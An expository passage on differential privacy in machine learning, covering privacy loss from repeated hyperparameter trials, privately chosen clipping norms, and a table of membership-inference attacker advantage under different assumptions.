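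Privacy loss can grow with the number of trials even when that number is fixed and only the best result is published. Suppose each trial has pure differential privacy with parameter ε, and including the target record makes a poor score e^ε times as likely. The best of k trials is poor only if all k are, so including the record makes that outcome e^(kε) times as likely. With ε = 0.1 and 20 trials, the factor is 7.4.

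Choosing the number of trials at random helps, because a poor best score may then mean only that there were few trials. Liu and Talwar proved in 2019 that the total privacy loss can be 3ε however many trials the developer expects to run. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Rényi Differential Privacy*, reduced this to 2ε with a different distribution for the number of trials. They also proved bounds in terms of Rényi divergence, which suit DP-SGD better and grow slowly with the expected number of trials. These results hold only if every trial is private and the developer keeps the other models secret.

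Smaller choices also need privacy budget if they depend on the private data. Yu and colleagues set the clipping norm for two datasets to the median gradient length in the private data, but did not include this in ε. They estimate that the omission matters little. With a separate budget of ε = 0.1, a private estimate of the median for the face photographs was 15.82, and the exact value was 15.73. Deciding when to stop training by checking accuracy on private records needs a budget for the same reason.

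### What each change buys at equal noise

Ertan and van Dijk propose comparing privacy definitions by the separation each gives at the same σ. This ranks the definitions in the same order as the advantage does. The table applies this comparison to one noisy sum with σ = 2.

| Situation | Advantage (points) | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversary, one record | 20 | 60% |
| Attacker does not know which of 100 similar people took part | 7 | 54% |
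| The same attacker, but the target's gradient has a direction of its own | 20 | 60% |
| Standard adversary, gradient of length C/2 | 10 | 55% |
| Standard adversary, four identical records | 68 | 84% |
| Four identical records, attacker does not know which of the 100 others took part | 29 | 64% |
| Standard adversary sees 20 separate releases | 74 | 87% |

Published results allow only rougher comparisons. For the CIFAR-10 layer trained without noise, the f-MIP calculation limits the advantage to 33 points, while the standard definition gives no useful limit. In Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, a tenth of the images had an ε of 2.7 or less. If the curves were Gaussian, an ε of 2.7 would correspond to an advantage of about 25 points, compared with 58 at the worst-case ε of 7.8. Zhu and colleagues limit the advantage to about 2 points after a million predictions, but they add noise to predictions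 instead of gradients, so their method and DP-SGD can't be compared at the same σ.

The changes can also offset one another. In the table, an attacker who does not know the other participants has an advantage of 29 points against someone with four records, more than the standard adversary has against someone with one. A developer who assumes a less informed attacker and one record per person may therefore underestimate the risk to people who contributed several.
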